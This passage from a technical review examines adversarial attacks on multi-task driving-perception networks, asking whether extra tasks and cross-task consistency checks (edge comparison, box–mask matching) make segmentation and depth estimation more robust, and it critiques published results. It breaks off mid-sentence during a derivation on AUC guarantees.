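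Cutting an attack's effective strength from 4 to 2.8 is a small obstacle for the attacker. For the network in *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training*, halving the strength of FGSM from ε = 4 to ε = 2 raised the share of the segmentation score that survived by less than eight percentage points, and a cut to 2.8 would raise it by even less.

Adding tasks helps a lot only if their gradients are nearly uncorrelated. With ten tasks, the factor falls to 0.32 at a correlation of ρ = 0, but only to 0.74 at ρ = 0.5, where it can't fall below 0.71 however many tasks are added.

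The factor also describes the average harm per task, not the total harm. With two unrelated tasks, attacking both raises each loss 71% as much as attacking that task alone would, so the total increase is 1.41 times that of a single-task attack.

The derivation doesn't require a shared encoder. The same formula would apply if a car ran separate networks for depth and segmentation on the same image. The protection comes from giving the attacker two targets, and training the tasks together affects that protection only by changing the gradients.

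### Assumptions that fail for depth and segmentation

The theorem assumes that the perturbation is small enough for the loss to increase linearly, that the attacker weights every task equally, and that the gradients have zero mean and the same distribution.

Mao and colleagues justify assuming zero-mean gradients by saying that training has converged. But convergence shrinks the gradient with respect to the network's weights, and the theorem concerns the gradient with respect to the image. The derivation above still works without zero means, as long as ρ stands for the average product of the gradients.

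The assumption that all gradients have the same typical size matters much more. Suppose the segmentation gradient is three times as long as the depth gradient and at right angles to it. A perturbation along their sum has 95% of its maximum possible effect on segmentation but only 32% of its maximum possible effect on depth.

Mao and colleagues ran into this problem when they added tasks one at a time to a network trained on Taskonomy. The joint gradient became shorter with every added task except depth, which made it longer. They suggest this is because depth values have no upper limit, which allows large losses and gradients.

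Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning*, found the opposite imbalance on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor images with measured depth. When they attacked the summed losses for segmentation, depth and surface normals, the pattern of damage was nearly the same as when they attacked segmentation alone. Which task dominates seems to depend on the network and on the scale of each loss, and an attacker can change that scale.

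The theorem also limits the overall length of the perturbation. Most attacks, including those in Mao and colleagues' experiments, instead limit the largest change to any colour value. Under that limit, vulnerability depends on the sum of the absolute gradient values. If the gradient values follow a bell curve, a second task reduces this sum by the same factor, √((1 + ρ)/2), so in theory the choice of limit should make little difference.

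### Small gains on Cityscapes, larger ones indoors

On Cityscapes, Mao and colleagues compared a network trained on both segmentation and depth with networks trained on only one of the two tasks. They used PGD to attack every task each network performed.

| | Single-task networks | Two-task network |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation mIoU, clean | 44.77% | 46.53% |
| Segmentation mIoU, attacked | 15.75% | 16.01% |
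| Absolute depth error, clean | 1.82 | 1.78 |
| Absolute depth error, attacked | 6.81 | 6.08 |

Adding the second task cut the depth error under attack by 11% but had almost no effect on segmentation. The two-task network kept 34.4% of its clean segmentation score under attack, slightly less than the single-task network's 35.2%.

They also tested single-task attacks, which the theorem does not cover. Such an attack uses only one task's gradient, so no other gradient can cancel it, and any benefit from a second task must come from what the encoder learned in training. With 100 PGD steps at ε = 4, the depth error was 10.8 for a network trained on depth alone and 9.69 for one that also learned segmentation. For segmentation, also training the network to reconstruct the input image raised the score under attack from 10.15% to 11.22%. Both segmentation networks had scored about 49% on clean images,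 so the attack still removed more than three quarters of their score.

The gains were larger on Taskonomy's indoor images. Mao and colleagues took 11 tasks and trained 110 networks, each with a main task and one auxiliary task that was there only to support it. They then attacked the main task with PGD at ε = 4. The auxiliary task improved performance under attack in 90 of the 110 networks, and the average improvement over all of them was 10.23%. The results for segmentation, depth and normals vary widely:

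| Task under attack | With segmentation added | With depth added | With normals added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | – | 45% better | 24% better |
| Depth | 59% better | – | 1% worse |
| Surface normals | 14% better | 5% worse | – |

Segmentation and depth helped each other a great deal. Depth and normals, which geometry ties together most closely, slightly harmed each other.

The count of 90 is weaker evidence than it looks because, for each pair, Mao and colleagues tried two weights for the auxiliary task and kept the one that did better under attack. If the auxiliary task had no effect and scores varied only by chance, the better of two networks would still beat a single comparison network two-thirds of the time, or in about 73 of the 110 cases.

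Multi-task training also improved robustness when added to adversarial training. On Cityscapes, an adversarially trained segmentation network scored 17.05% against Houdini, an attack that targets the mIoU score directly. Training the network to predict depth as well raised the score to 19.45%.

Klingner's group had reported a larger benefit on driving images in *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness*. They trained a network on segmentation and depth together, then removed the depth decoder and attacked segmentation with FGSM. At ε = 8, this network kept 31.9% of its clean score, while a network trained on segmentation alone kept 9.6%. At ε = 1, the figures were 63.5% and 51.0%.

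With the depth decoder gone, no second gradient could hinder the attacker, so this benefit too must come from training. The extra images may have contributed as much as the extra task, because the depth decoder learned from KITTI images that the segmentation-only network never saw. When the researchers stopped the depth gradients from reaching the encoder, segmentation on clean images was still more accurate than in the single-task network. They concluded that the variety of the images explained at least part of the improvement.

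### A larger test finds no reliable gain

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, tested the claim on 935 combinations of the same 11 Taskonomy tasks. When they limited the overall length of the perturbation, as the theorem does, they confirmed Mao and colleagues' conclusions. When they limited the largest change to any colour value, extra tasks gave no reliable protection, whether the attacker targeted one task or all of them. The benefit was also unreliable at any strength above ε = 4.

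Two-task networks with larger encoders did worse. When the attacker targeted one task, 80% of those built on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts. Both encoders are much deeper than the ResNet-18 in Klingner and colleagues' detector.

Ghamizi and colleagues measure vulnerability by the relative rise in a task's error, so a value of 0.82 means that the error grew by 82%. These are their results for PGD attacks on a single task at ε = 8, using ResNet-18:

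| Task under attack | Trained alone | With segmentation | With depth | With normals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.82 | – | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Depth | 5.61 | 5.74 | – | 6.88 |
| Surface normals | 10.82 | 7.43 | 9.48 | – |

Adding a second task made segmentation and depth more vulnerable but normals less vulnerable. The paper's text describes a more consistent result, with no single-task network more vulnerable than the multi-task networks for the same task.

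The segmentation metric may exaggerate the harm an attack does. Judging by its definition, the error is 1 − IoU, which cannot exceed 1. If an attack reduces the IoU from 45% to zero, the error rises from 0.55 to 1, an increase of 82%. If the IoU starts at 46.3%, the increase is 86%. A network that does better on clean images can therefore appear more vulnerable simply because its error starts lower.

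Even so, the two studies have conflicting results on pairing segmentation with depth, although both used Taskonomy and a ResNet-18 encoder. Mao and colleagues used half the perturbation strength and gave the auxiliary task a weight of 0.1 or less, while Ghamizi and colleagues weighted both tasks equally. A benefit that depends on such settings is a weak basis for a safety claim. The larger study also left out driving images, because Ghamizi and colleagues considered Cityscapes unsuitable: it has less variety, and networks trained on it are already weak against single-task attacks.

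### What each added task contributes

Ghamizi and colleagues argue that the vulnerability of the individual tasks matters more than their number. They define a task's marginal vulnerability as the change in the network's vulnerability when the attacker adds that task to the ones already under attack. For equally weighted tasks, they prove that

marginal vulnerability ≤ ε · ( average |g_new| + largest average |gᵢ| among the existing tasks ).

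Neither the number of tasks nor their correlation appears in this limit.

Adding a second task can make a network more or less vulnerable, depending on the tasks. Suppose the depth gradient has length 1, the segmentation gradient has length 3, and they are at right angles. Their average has length √10/2, or about 1.58. Adding segmentation to a depth network therefore raises its vulnerability from 1 to 1.58, while adding depth to a segmentation network lowers it from 3 to 1.58.

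Their measurements are consistent with this. They trained a network on five tasks and added the tasks to the attack one at a time, in different orders. Vulnerability often rose as the number of tasks grew, and in the four orders they show, segmentation was the main cause. The proof alone is weaker evidence because it gives only an upper limit. That limit is always positive, so it would hold even if every added task made the network safer.

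They also tried to reduce the influence of vulnerable tasks by changing the loss weights in training. For depth paired with segmentation, this cut the rise in depth error under PGD from 5.74 to 1.25. The improvement disappeared under Auto-PGD, a stronger attack that adjusts its own step size. Under this attack, depth error rose by 18.27 with the new weights and 17.17 with equal ones, compared with 23.88 for a network trained on depth alone. Segmentation therefore gave depth some protection against Auto-PGD after appearing to harm it slightly under ordinary PGD, which shows that rankings based on a single attack can easily reverse under another.

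### Shared encoders and training methods

In a December 2025 journal article, Zhang and colleagues tested whether sharing an encoder makes tasks easier to attack together by comparing networks that share none, some, or all of the encoder's layers. On NYUv2 at ε = 8, one of their strongest attacks worsened performance by an average of 87.58% for fully separate networks and 108.57% for a fully shared encoder. They conclude that sharing increases vulnerability, partly because damage spreads more easily from one task to another.

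Their other results complicate this conclusion. On NYUv2, this attack did the most damage (122.50%) to a network that shared only a small part of its encoder. On a small version of Taskonomy with five tasks, the same attack did more damage to separate networks (270.25%) than to a fully shared one (192.85%). A carmaker could not tell from these figures which design is safer.

The training method also affects robustness. *From Dual Tracking to Clipping* (2026) compares ways of balancing tasks during training on images of two or three handwritten digits. Under FGSM attacks on the summed task gradients, networks trained with established balancing methods lost more accuracy than those trained with the paper's new methods. The networks had the same number of tasks, so that cannot explain the difference.

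A second target can even help the attacker. *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation* (2020) computed universal perturbations, each meant to work on many different images. Those aimed at depth and segmentation together worked much better than those aimed at depth alone. The paper suggests that segmentation supplied additional information about the scene. For a small perturbation tailored to one image, the theorem rules out any such benefit for the attack on depth, because the depth gradient is already the best direction for harming depth. A universal perturbation has no single ideal direction, so the conflict between tasks may matter less.

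### From damage to disagreement

Even where the theorem holds, it limits only the combined rise in the losses. It does not determine whether the damaged outputs contradict each other. An attack on an image of a van could raise the combined loss in several ways:

| Depth map | Segmentation map | Do the edges conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Van missing | yes |
| Van missing | Van missing | no |
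| Van too far away, outline correct | Van labelled as a bus, outline correct | no |

The depth and segmentation losses each compare one output with the truth, not with the other output. The depth loss rises whether the predicted depth map shows the van too close, too far away or not at all. The errors in the two outputs can therefore match even when the gradients are unrelated, and false edges can appear in different places even when the gradients are identical.

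Robustness can also make detection harder. If a second task did limit the damage from a perturbation, both outputs would stay closer to the truth and so agree more. That would be good for the car, but it would give the detector less disagreement to detect.

A consistency check works best when an attack damages the outputs unevenly, because an output that stays nearly correct will disagree with the damaged one. The damage was uneven when Ghamizi and colleagues attacked segmentation and depth together. The segmentation error rose by 0.85, almost the same as the 0.86 under an attack on segmentation alone, but the depth error rose by only 1.99, compared with 5.74 under an attack on depth alone.

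However, this imbalance came from adding two losses of different scale, and the attacker decides how to weight them. *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that damage one chosen task while preserving the others. A limit on total damage does not determine how that damage is divided among the tasks.

The correlation in the theorem is also the wrong one for an attacker who wants the outputs to match. Such an attacker would choose a false scene, for example an empty road, and push both outputs towards it. The relevant correlation is between the gradient that removes the van from the depth map and the gradient that removes it from the segmentation map. This correlation could be high even if the ordinary losses are unrelated, because both decoders may rely on the same encoder features to recognise the van. At ρ = 0.9, the factor is 0.97, so targeting both maps would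 reduce the effect on each by only about 3%.

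## What an attack on one task does to the others

In tests, attacking one task usually damages the others too, sometimes in matching ways. A consistency check may therefore have no intact output to compare with the attacked one. A prediction can also go badly wrong without any of its edges moving, so a check that compares only edges can miss the error.

### Four tasks on a fisheye camera

Sobh and colleagues attacked their four-task network on WoodScape, a dataset of street scenes from fisheye cameras, which have very wide lenses. They attacked one task at a time on 100 random test images, in 50 small steps, and measured the effect on all four tasks. The table gives the white-box results. The last row shows the effect of slightly blurring unattacked images.

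| Attack on | Distance (shift) | Segmentation | Motion | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, untargeted | 0.126 | −14% | −3.1% | −13.4% |
| Distance, targeted | 0.288 | −40% | −4.4% | −38.9% |
| Segmentation, untargeted | 0.032 | −86.8% | −5.0% | −37.6% |
| Segmentation, targeted | 0.017 | −32.0% | −4.0% | −21.3% |
| Motion, untargeted | 0.018 | −11.1% | −25.9% | −18.9% |
| Motion, targeted | 0.010 | −2.4% | −14.7% | −7.1% |
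| Detection, untargeted | 0.012 | −5.1% | −2.1% | −39.8% |
| Detection, targeted | 0.018 | −15.0% | −3.0% | −71.9% |
| No attack, slight blur | 0.026 | −4.4% | −2.6% | −34.3% |

The percentages are relative to the clean score, so the untargeted attack on segmentation cut mIoU from about 50% to 7%. The distance column gives the root mean square difference from the network's prediction on the clean image, so 0 would mean no change.

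Attacks on other tasks seem to have almost no effect on motion, mainly because of how the test worked. The motion decoder uses two consecutive frames to tell moving objects from static ones, and the researchers perturbed only one of them. Even attacks aimed at motion itself reduced its performance by no more than 25.9%. An attacker who perturbed every frame would alter both of the decoder's inputs and might do much more damage.

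The blurred images help show which side effects matter. Blurring alone lowered object detection's score by a third, so its 37.6% loss during the attack on segmentation may mostly reflect how fragile object detection is. Segmentation lost only 4.4% to blurring, so its 40% loss under the targeted attack on distance is a genuine side effect.

Attacking segmentation had little effect on depth, changing the predicted distances about as much as blurring did. The segmentation map was ruined while the distance map stayed nearly intact, and a consistency check depends on this kind of mismatch.

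### Hiding people in both maps at once

Another network shows stronger effects in both directions. In *UniNet*, Gurulingan, Arani and Zonooz (2021) trained one network for five tasks on Cityscapes and attacked it with PGD. Here ε is the largest change allowed to any colour value, and the depth error is the root mean square error in metres.

| Attack on | Segmentation mIoU | Depth error |
|---|---|---|
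| Nothing | 73.9% | 5.5 |
| Segmentation, ε = 1 | 36.5% | 8.5 |
| Depth, ε = 1 | 54.9% | 21.3 |
| Segmentation, ε = 4 | 13.8% | 15.0 |
| Depth, ε = 4 | 26.0% | 40.3 |

At ε = 1, attacking segmentation halved the segmentation score and raised the depth error by about half. At ε = 4, attacking either task ruined the predictions for both. Segmentation and depth share a decoder as well as the encoder in this network, so they may be more closely coupled than in Klingner and colleagues' detector.

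Gurulingan and colleagues also used a targeted attack at ε = 2 to hide people from the segmentation map by replacing them with the nearest background. The IoU for people fell from 77.8% to 10.4%. In most of the published pictures, the people disappear from the depth map too, although the attack did not target depth. Both maps then show an empty street, so comparing them would not reveal the attack.

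The averages suggest that people usually disappeared less completely from the depth map than in these pictures. The segmentation attack raised the depth error on people from 5.0 to 9.2 metres, whereas an attack on the depth map itself raised it to 35.2 metres. The segmentation attack therefore probably left parts of many people's shapes in the depth map, and a sensitive check might still detect them.

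When an attack hid people from the depth map, the network still segmented most of them in the right places, though with distorted outlines. The segmentation IoU for people fell only to 49.3%. The researchers saw the same pattern in a second network with a very different design. They concluded that segmentation affects depth more than the reverse.

The results of Sobh and colleagues suggest the opposite, but a percentage loss in mIoU can't be compared directly with a rise in depth error. Neither study shows which task an attacker should target to damage both.

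### Whether a shared encoder makes tasks fail together

*Improving Online Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation* (Klingner, Bär and colleagues, 2021) relies on segmentation and depth estimation failing together. Its method estimates how well a car's segmentation is working while the car drives, when no correct labels are available. It compares the predicted depth with distances from a laser scanner (LiDAR), then uses a fitted curve to convert the depth accuracy into an expected segmentation score.

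The experiment applied random noise, FGSM and PGD to 150 KITTI images at strengths from 0.25 to 32. The table shows the correlation between depth accuracy and segmentation score.

| Network | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.67 |
| Shared encoder, both tasks trained together | 0.77 |
| Shared encoder, trained in stages | 0.84 |
| Shared encoder and four shared decoder layers, trained in stages | 0.88 |

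The two scores were hardly related on clean images, so the correlation comes from how they fall when the images are perturbed. Sharing layers seems to make the tasks fail together more often.

However, these correlations combine weak and strong perturbations. Stronger perturbations do more damage to both tasks, which would produce a high correlation even if the tasks had nothing else in common. This probably explains much of the 0.67 correlation for separate networks. The correlations do not show whether, at a fixed strength, images with large depth errors also have large segmentation errors.

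The scores also don't show where the errors are. Both scores can halve because the same cars are missing from both maps, or because the two maps are wrong in different places. The laser scanner can expose a wrong depth map in either case, but comparing the two maps would work only in the second.

An attack on one task can harm another even when their models share no weights. Chen and colleagues computed a perturbation for an object detector and applied it to separate instance segmentation models. The mAP fell from 19.8% to 1.5% for a model with the same type of encoder, and from 21.0% to 9.4% for one with a very different encoder.

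Many vision systems now build on the same large, pre-trained encoders, which gives attackers a common target. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) compute perturbations that disrupt the encoder's features without targeting any task. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that a similar attack greatly increased depth error for models built on the encoder DINOv2, though an attack designed for depth did more damage.

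An attack on one task does not always harm the others. The selective attacks in *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* left the other tasks performing as well as they did without an attack, on both Cityscapes and indoor images.

### Detection rates when PGD attacks one task

Klingner and colleagues tested their edge detector against PGD attacks on segmentation alone and on depth alone. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that the detector flagged at a 5% false alarm rate. The segmentation rows repeat the PGD results given earlier.

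| Attack on | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, KITTI | 6 | 5 | 31 | 71 | 96 | 91 | 50.0 |
| Depth, KITTI | 5 | 5 | 16 | 64 | 100 | 100 | 48.3 |
| Segmentation, Cityscapes | 10 | 37 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 71.8 |
| Depth, Cityscapes | 6 | 23 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67.3 |

Weak attacks on depth are clearly harder to detect than weak attacks on segmentation. At ε = 4 on KITTI, the detector flags 32 of 200 images when the attack targets depth and 62 when it targets segmentation. Klingner and colleagues call the results for the two tasks similar, which is true of the averages.

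These rates give little support to the idea that the detector catches attacks on one task because they make the outputs disagree. Gaussian noise, which targets no task, has higher average detection rates at the same strengths, 60.5% on KITTI and 76.5% on Cityscapes. The detector may be reacting mainly to noise in the image, as the earlier comparison with FGSM also suggested.

### Errors that leave the edges in place

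The detector's formulas show that some serious errors cannot change the score for segmentation and depth. Suppose an attack multiplies every predicted depth by the same number c. Each inverse depth η becomes η/c, and so does the average inverse depth η̄. The normalised value is then

(η/c) / (η̄/c) = η/η̄,

the same as before. With c = 2, a car 10 metres away appears to be 20 metres away, but every depth edge keeps its place and strength. The only exception is far from the camera. The network cannot predict depths above 100, so anything beyond 50 metres would end up at 100, and the faint edges between distant objects would disappear.

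Attacks of this kind exist, although the published ones use smaller factors. In *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020) attacked Monodepth2, whose output formula the detector's depth decoder uses. They changed colour values by at most about 5/255 and moved the whole scene 10% closer or farther, with less than about 0.5% error. They also shifted it by 30% with little error. A correct depth map shifted by 30% would score 0% on the usual accuracy measure, δ < 1.25, but its edges would hardly change.

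The detector might still flag such an image because of the added noise, which averaged about four steps for a 10% shift. But Wong and colleagues achieved most of a 10% shift with changes of at most half a step. Noise that weak would probably not trigger an alarm, since the detector flags only 6% of KITTI images under FGSM at ε = 1. The attack was slow, taking about 12 seconds per image on a 2020 computer, and did not carry over to other networks.

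The detector can similarly miss attacks on segmentation, because it checks only whether neighbouring classes differ, not which classes they are. Giving a whole object the wrong class can leave its outline in place, as with the van labelled as a bus. An attack could swap the labels of all cars and all people without moving an edge. The outline disappears only where the new class matches a neighbour, for instance where a car is labelled "road" and merges with the road beneath it.

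Real attacks come close to changing labels without changing outlines. The targeted segmentation attack of Sobh and colleagues relabelled vehicles as "void", a class for pixels that belong to no other class, in half of the images and did the same to the road in the rest. Where it succeeded completely, a vehicle would lose its label but keep its outline. Gurulingan and colleagues' attack on segmentation swapped the labels of cars and people but did not always preserve their outlines. In one picture, several people merged into a shape like the lower part of a car, which would create some disagreement with a correct depth map.

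### Why untargeted attacks are usually an easier test

Klingner and colleagues used only untargeted attacks. Any wrong output counts as a success for such an attack, so neighbouring pixels can go wrong in different ways, which creates edges where the scene has none and breaks up real outlines. An edge comparison is best at detecting these scattered errors.

A targeted attack usually aims for a plausible map, such as the correct map with one pedestrian missing, so most edges stay in place. High detection rates against untargeted attacks therefore don't show that the detector would detect targeted ones.

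Which attacks are easier to detect also depends on what the detector measures. The uncertainty-based detectors of Maag and colleagues had trouble with untargeted iterative attacks. They did better against attacks that deleted all cars or all people, with an AUC between 0.80 and 1 on one network, even though most pixels kept their labels. The edge detector could not use this uncertainty because it uses only the final classes, not the probabilities.

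### Small errors and separate scores for patches

An image-wide score hardly changes when only a small area is wrong. In the earlier example, a pedestrian missing from the segmentation map lowered the score by less than 0.01. If the perturbation covers the whole image, noise outside that area may still trigger an alarm.

An attacker who changes only a small part of the image avoids even that. A 60-by-60-pixel perturbation affects about 4% of the windows that SSIM compares. The image–segmentation score averages 0.21 on clean images, so if it fell to zero in all those windows, the average would drop by less than 0.01.

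Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may do worse on local perturbations, and Chen and colleagues make the same criticism. Klingner and colleagues suggest running the detector separately on patches of the image.

For example, a 640 by 192 image divides into 30 patches, each 64 pixels square. If the missing pedestrian is 20 pixels wide and 60 tall and falls inside one patch, it affects almost half of that patch's windows and could lower the patch's score by about 0.23.

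Checking 30 patches per image also gives each image 30 chances to cause a false alarm. If the detector flagged 5% of clean patches independently, 79% of clean images would contain at least one flagged patch. At 20 images per second, it would raise nearly 16 false alarms every second. To keep the rate to 5% of clean images, it could flag only about 0.17% of clean patches. The 200 KITTI validation images contain 6,000 such patches, so the threshold would depend on the ten lowest scores among them.

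Whether patches would help despite this stricter threshold depends on how their scores vary. Suppose the image-wide score of one pair follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03. There are two extreme cases:

- If the patches in an image vary independently, each patch's score has a standard deviation of about 0.16, and the threshold lies about 0.48 below the average. A fall of 0.23 would rarely be enough. The chance of an alarm would be about 11%, compared with 9% for the image-wide score.
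- If all the patches in an image rise and fall together, each patch's score has a standard deviation of only 0.03, and the detector would almost always notice the missing pedestrian.

Real images probably fall between these cases. Klingner and colleagues did not test the detector on patches. Measuring how patch scores vary on clean images would be an easy first step.

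## Comparing object boxes with object masks

The edge detector does not use object classes, so it can miss a van labelled as a bus. Chen and colleagues instead compare whole objects and their labels, in work presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025 before the 2026 paper. One network draws boxes around objects, and a separate network performs instance segmentation. If the two networks detect different objects, the consistency check raises an alarm.

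### Counting matches

A box and a mask match if they have the same label and overlap enough. Chen and colleagues measure the overlap as IoU, using the box around each mask rather than the mask's exact shape, so a mask with a ragged outline can still match.

Suppose one network reports a boxes, the other reports b masks, and m of them match. The matched shares are m/a and m/b, and the consistency score is their harmonic mean:

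C = 2 / (a/m + b/m) = 2m / (a + b)

With 10 boxes, 8 masks and 6 matches, the matched shares are 0.6 of the boxes and 0.75 of the masks, and the score, their harmonic mean, is 12/18, or 0.67. An ordinary average would be almost the same here, but the two differ when one network reports far more objects than the other. With 100 boxes, 5 masks and 5 matches, the ordinary average is 0.53, but the harmonic mean is below 0.1. An attack that fills one output with false objects therefore lowers the score sharply. On an empty road the formula gives 0/0, so engineers have to decide separately how to treat that case.

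The score counts objects over the whole image, so a single missing object has little effect in a busy scene. If both networks report the same ten objects and an attack removes one pedestrian from the boxes, the score falls from 1 to 18/19, or 0.95. With only two objects, it falls to 0.67. But an ordinary mistake on a quiet road can also lower the score to 0.67, so a threshold low enough to allow such mistakes would miss the attack in the busy scene.

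### Results for 30 pairs of networks

Chen and colleagues paired each of six object detectors with each of five instance segmentation models, which gave 30 pairs. They attacked one network in each pair with 40 steps of PGD at ε = 16, using the 1,000 images from BDD100K. The next table shows how these attacks affected accuracy and consistency.

| Attack on | Object detection mAP | Instance segmentation mAP | Consistency score |
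|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.8% | 19.8% | 0.91 |
| Object detection | 0.04% | 7.1% | 0.10 |
| Instance segmentation | 18.2% | 0.01% | 0.06 |

The consistency score fell from 0.91 to 0.10 or less. Every pair reached an AUC above 0.85, most exceeded 0.95, and the best reached 0.999.

These AUCs apply to a very strong attack. Chen and colleagues also varied the strength of attacks on Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, and measured the effect on Mask R-CNN, a segmentation model with the same type of encoder:

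| mAP | Clean | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (attacked) | 30.2% | 28.4% | 25.4% | 18.7% | 4.2% | 0.18% |
| Mask R-CNN (not attacked) | 19.8% | 18.9% | 17.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 1.5% |

At ε = 16 the attacked network is useless, and an attacker could do most of that damage at half the strength. The check works less well against weaker attacks, since the AUC rises with ε. Missing the weakest attacks matters less here than it did for the edge detector. At ε = 1 Faster R-CNN loses only 6% of its score, whereas FGSM at the same nominal strength lowered the score of the segmentation network from Klingner's group by more than a third. Missed attacks are a greater concern around ε = 4, where Faster R-CNN has lost 38% of its score and the two outputs may still agree fairly well.

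### Why similar networks disagreed most

An attack on one network should be less likely to affect a very different network, so a very different network should be the best one to compare it with. Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018) made this argument for image classifiers in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*. They gave each image to two classifiers with different designs and trained a third model to recognise attacks from the two sets of class probabilities. The third model distinguished clean images from altered ones with at least 90% accuracy.

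Chen and colleagues found the opposite. Their best pairs combined R-CNN-family networks with ResNet encoders, and attacks transfer easily between such networks. When an attack transferred, both networks detected objects that were not there, but the objects differed in number, size and label. Pairs with different encoders or designs had lower AUCs.

An attack can therefore make two outputs disagree by ruining only one of them or by ruining both in different ways. The R-CNN pairs show that a check can work even when both outputs are wrong, as long as their errors don't match, whereas the usual argument for comparing tasks relies on one output staying correct.

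How often two networks' errors match depends on how many wrong answers are possible. A deepfake detector that labels images only as "real" or "fake" has one possible wrong answer for a fake image, so two fooled detectors always agree. Similar networks make a poor pair for such a task. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) compared 60 of these detectors in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* and found that sharing an encoder raised the success rate of transferred attacks by 22 percentage points under one of two attack methods. Under the other method, shared pretraining and training data mattered most.

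In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) found that when an attack on one ten-class classifier also fooled another, both mostly chose the same wrong class. But in one test, two networks with the same design and starting weights still made different mistakes on about 20% of the attacked images.

An object detector can produce any number of false detections, of any size and anywhere in the image. Two fooled networks are unlikely to produce the same ones, which probably explains why the attack's transfer between networks helped Chen and colleagues' check, although it would harm a check on classifiers.

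Their explanation of the weaker pairs is less convincing. They say that attacks transfer poorly between different networks and so cause little inconsistency. But if an attack ruins one output and leaves the other correct, the two should disagree strongly. Their own results show this. The attack on instance segmentation left object detection with 61% of its score, and consistency fell to 0.06, the lowest value in the table. Elsewhere, they explain the low consistency scores under single-task attacks by saying that the other task is relatively unaffected.

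A better explanation may be that some pairs disagree even without an attack. Mask2Former, the only segmentation model in the study without a ResNet encoder, reported many objects on clean images. If an object detector correctly reports 10 objects and the segmentation model reports the same 10 plus 20 false ones, the clean score is only 0.5, so an attack cannot lower it as much. Chen and colleagues found clean and attacked scores hard to separate when they paired Mask2Former with Faster R-CNN, especially when the attack targeted Mask2Former. Since Mask2Former differed from the other segmentation models in both its encoder and its clean output, results from its pairs are weak evidence about which encoders to choose.

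### Whether the tasks need to differ

The best pair, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, hardly tests whether comparing different tasks works. Mask R-CNN is essentially Faster R-CNN with an extra branch that predicts masks, and the consistency score uses only boxes and labels. The check is therefore close to comparing two object detectors trained on different images, 70,000 for object detection and 7,000 for instance segmentation.

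*AdROD* (Wu, Guo et al., 2026) shows that disagreement within one task can also reveal an attack. For each frame, the system creates a new set of object detectors by making small random changes to a trained detector's weights, and it transforms the input differently for each one. When an adversarial patch hides a stop sign, some detectors still find it with reasonable confidence and others don't. The system uses this variation in confidence to tell a real object under attack from an ordinary false detection, so that it can restore the real object.

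This approach takes more computation than comparing two networks. On a small computer for vehicles, a single detector processed 66.9 images per second and a set of ten processed 5.4. Wu and colleagues therefore offer a second mode that runs one detector and generates the others only when a tracked object suddenly disappears.

Chen and colleagues tested only pairs of networks that perform different tasks. To find out whether the second task adds anything, they would have to replace the segmentation model with another object detector of similar accuracy and repeat the attacks. If the AUC stayed at 0.999, the benefit would come from having two networks.

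### A printed stop sign

Chen and colleagues also tried the check on a road. They printed a stop sign designed to fool their object detector, using the attack from *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018), a paper by a different research group. A test car with a front camera approached the sign from 50 metres away. At 25 and 20 metres the object detector failed on the sign, but the segmentation model still found it. The check logged an alarm, which had no effect on the car's driving.

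The test shows that the check can run on a car's own processor and respond to a physical attack, but it provides very little evidence about reliability. The paper reports results for one sign at two distances, without an unaltered sign for comparison or a count of false alarms during the test.

The original *ShapeShifter* tests were more thorough. The researchers placed a real stop sign beside each altered one and filmed both from a moving car. In three videos totalling 1,217 frames, the object detector found the real sign in every frame and recognised an altered one as a stop sign only once.

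They also ran other object detectors on photographs of the altered signs, which is relevant to the choice of a partner network. The table shows how many of 15 photographs each detector still found a stop sign in. The attack targeted the detector in the top row.

| Object detector | Sign made to look like a person | Sign made to look like a sports ball | Sign with no particular target |
|---|---|---|---|
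| Faster R-CNN, Inception-V2 (attacked) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-ResNet-V2 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 15 | 13 | 15 |

A second object detector with a ResNet encoder would have exposed nearly all of these signs, so the segmentation model's success on the road does not show that the second model had to perform a different task. The road test also worked because one output stayed correct, which did not happen in the digital attacks on similar networks.

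The second row suggests that pairing similar networks can work poorly against attacks that hide objects. Two networks may detect different false objects, but if both miss the same sign, their outputs agree. The detector with the related Inception-ResNet-V2 encoder found no stop sign in any of the 15 photographs of the sports-ball sign, and the attacked detector found none in 14 of them. Comparing this pair could reveal the attack only if the networks gave the sign different wrong labels. Chen and colleagues' advice to pair similar networks therefore suits attacks that create false objects. To protect against hidden pedestrians or signs, engineers would want a second network that the attack does not affect.

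### What an AUC of 0.999 guarantees

Chen and colleagues report 99.9% as both the AUC and the detection rate of their best pair, but they do not state a false alarm rate for that detection rate. The detection rate, unlike the AUC, depends on where the threshold is set.

The AUC does set a lower limit on the detection rate. Suppose a detector catches a share D of attacked images at a false alarm rate F. At false alarm rates below F, it can catch at most D, and above F, it can catch at most all of them. The area under the curve is therefore at most FD + (1 − F), which rearranges to

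1 − D ≤ (1 − AUC) / F.

For an AUC of 0.999, this gives the following guarantees:

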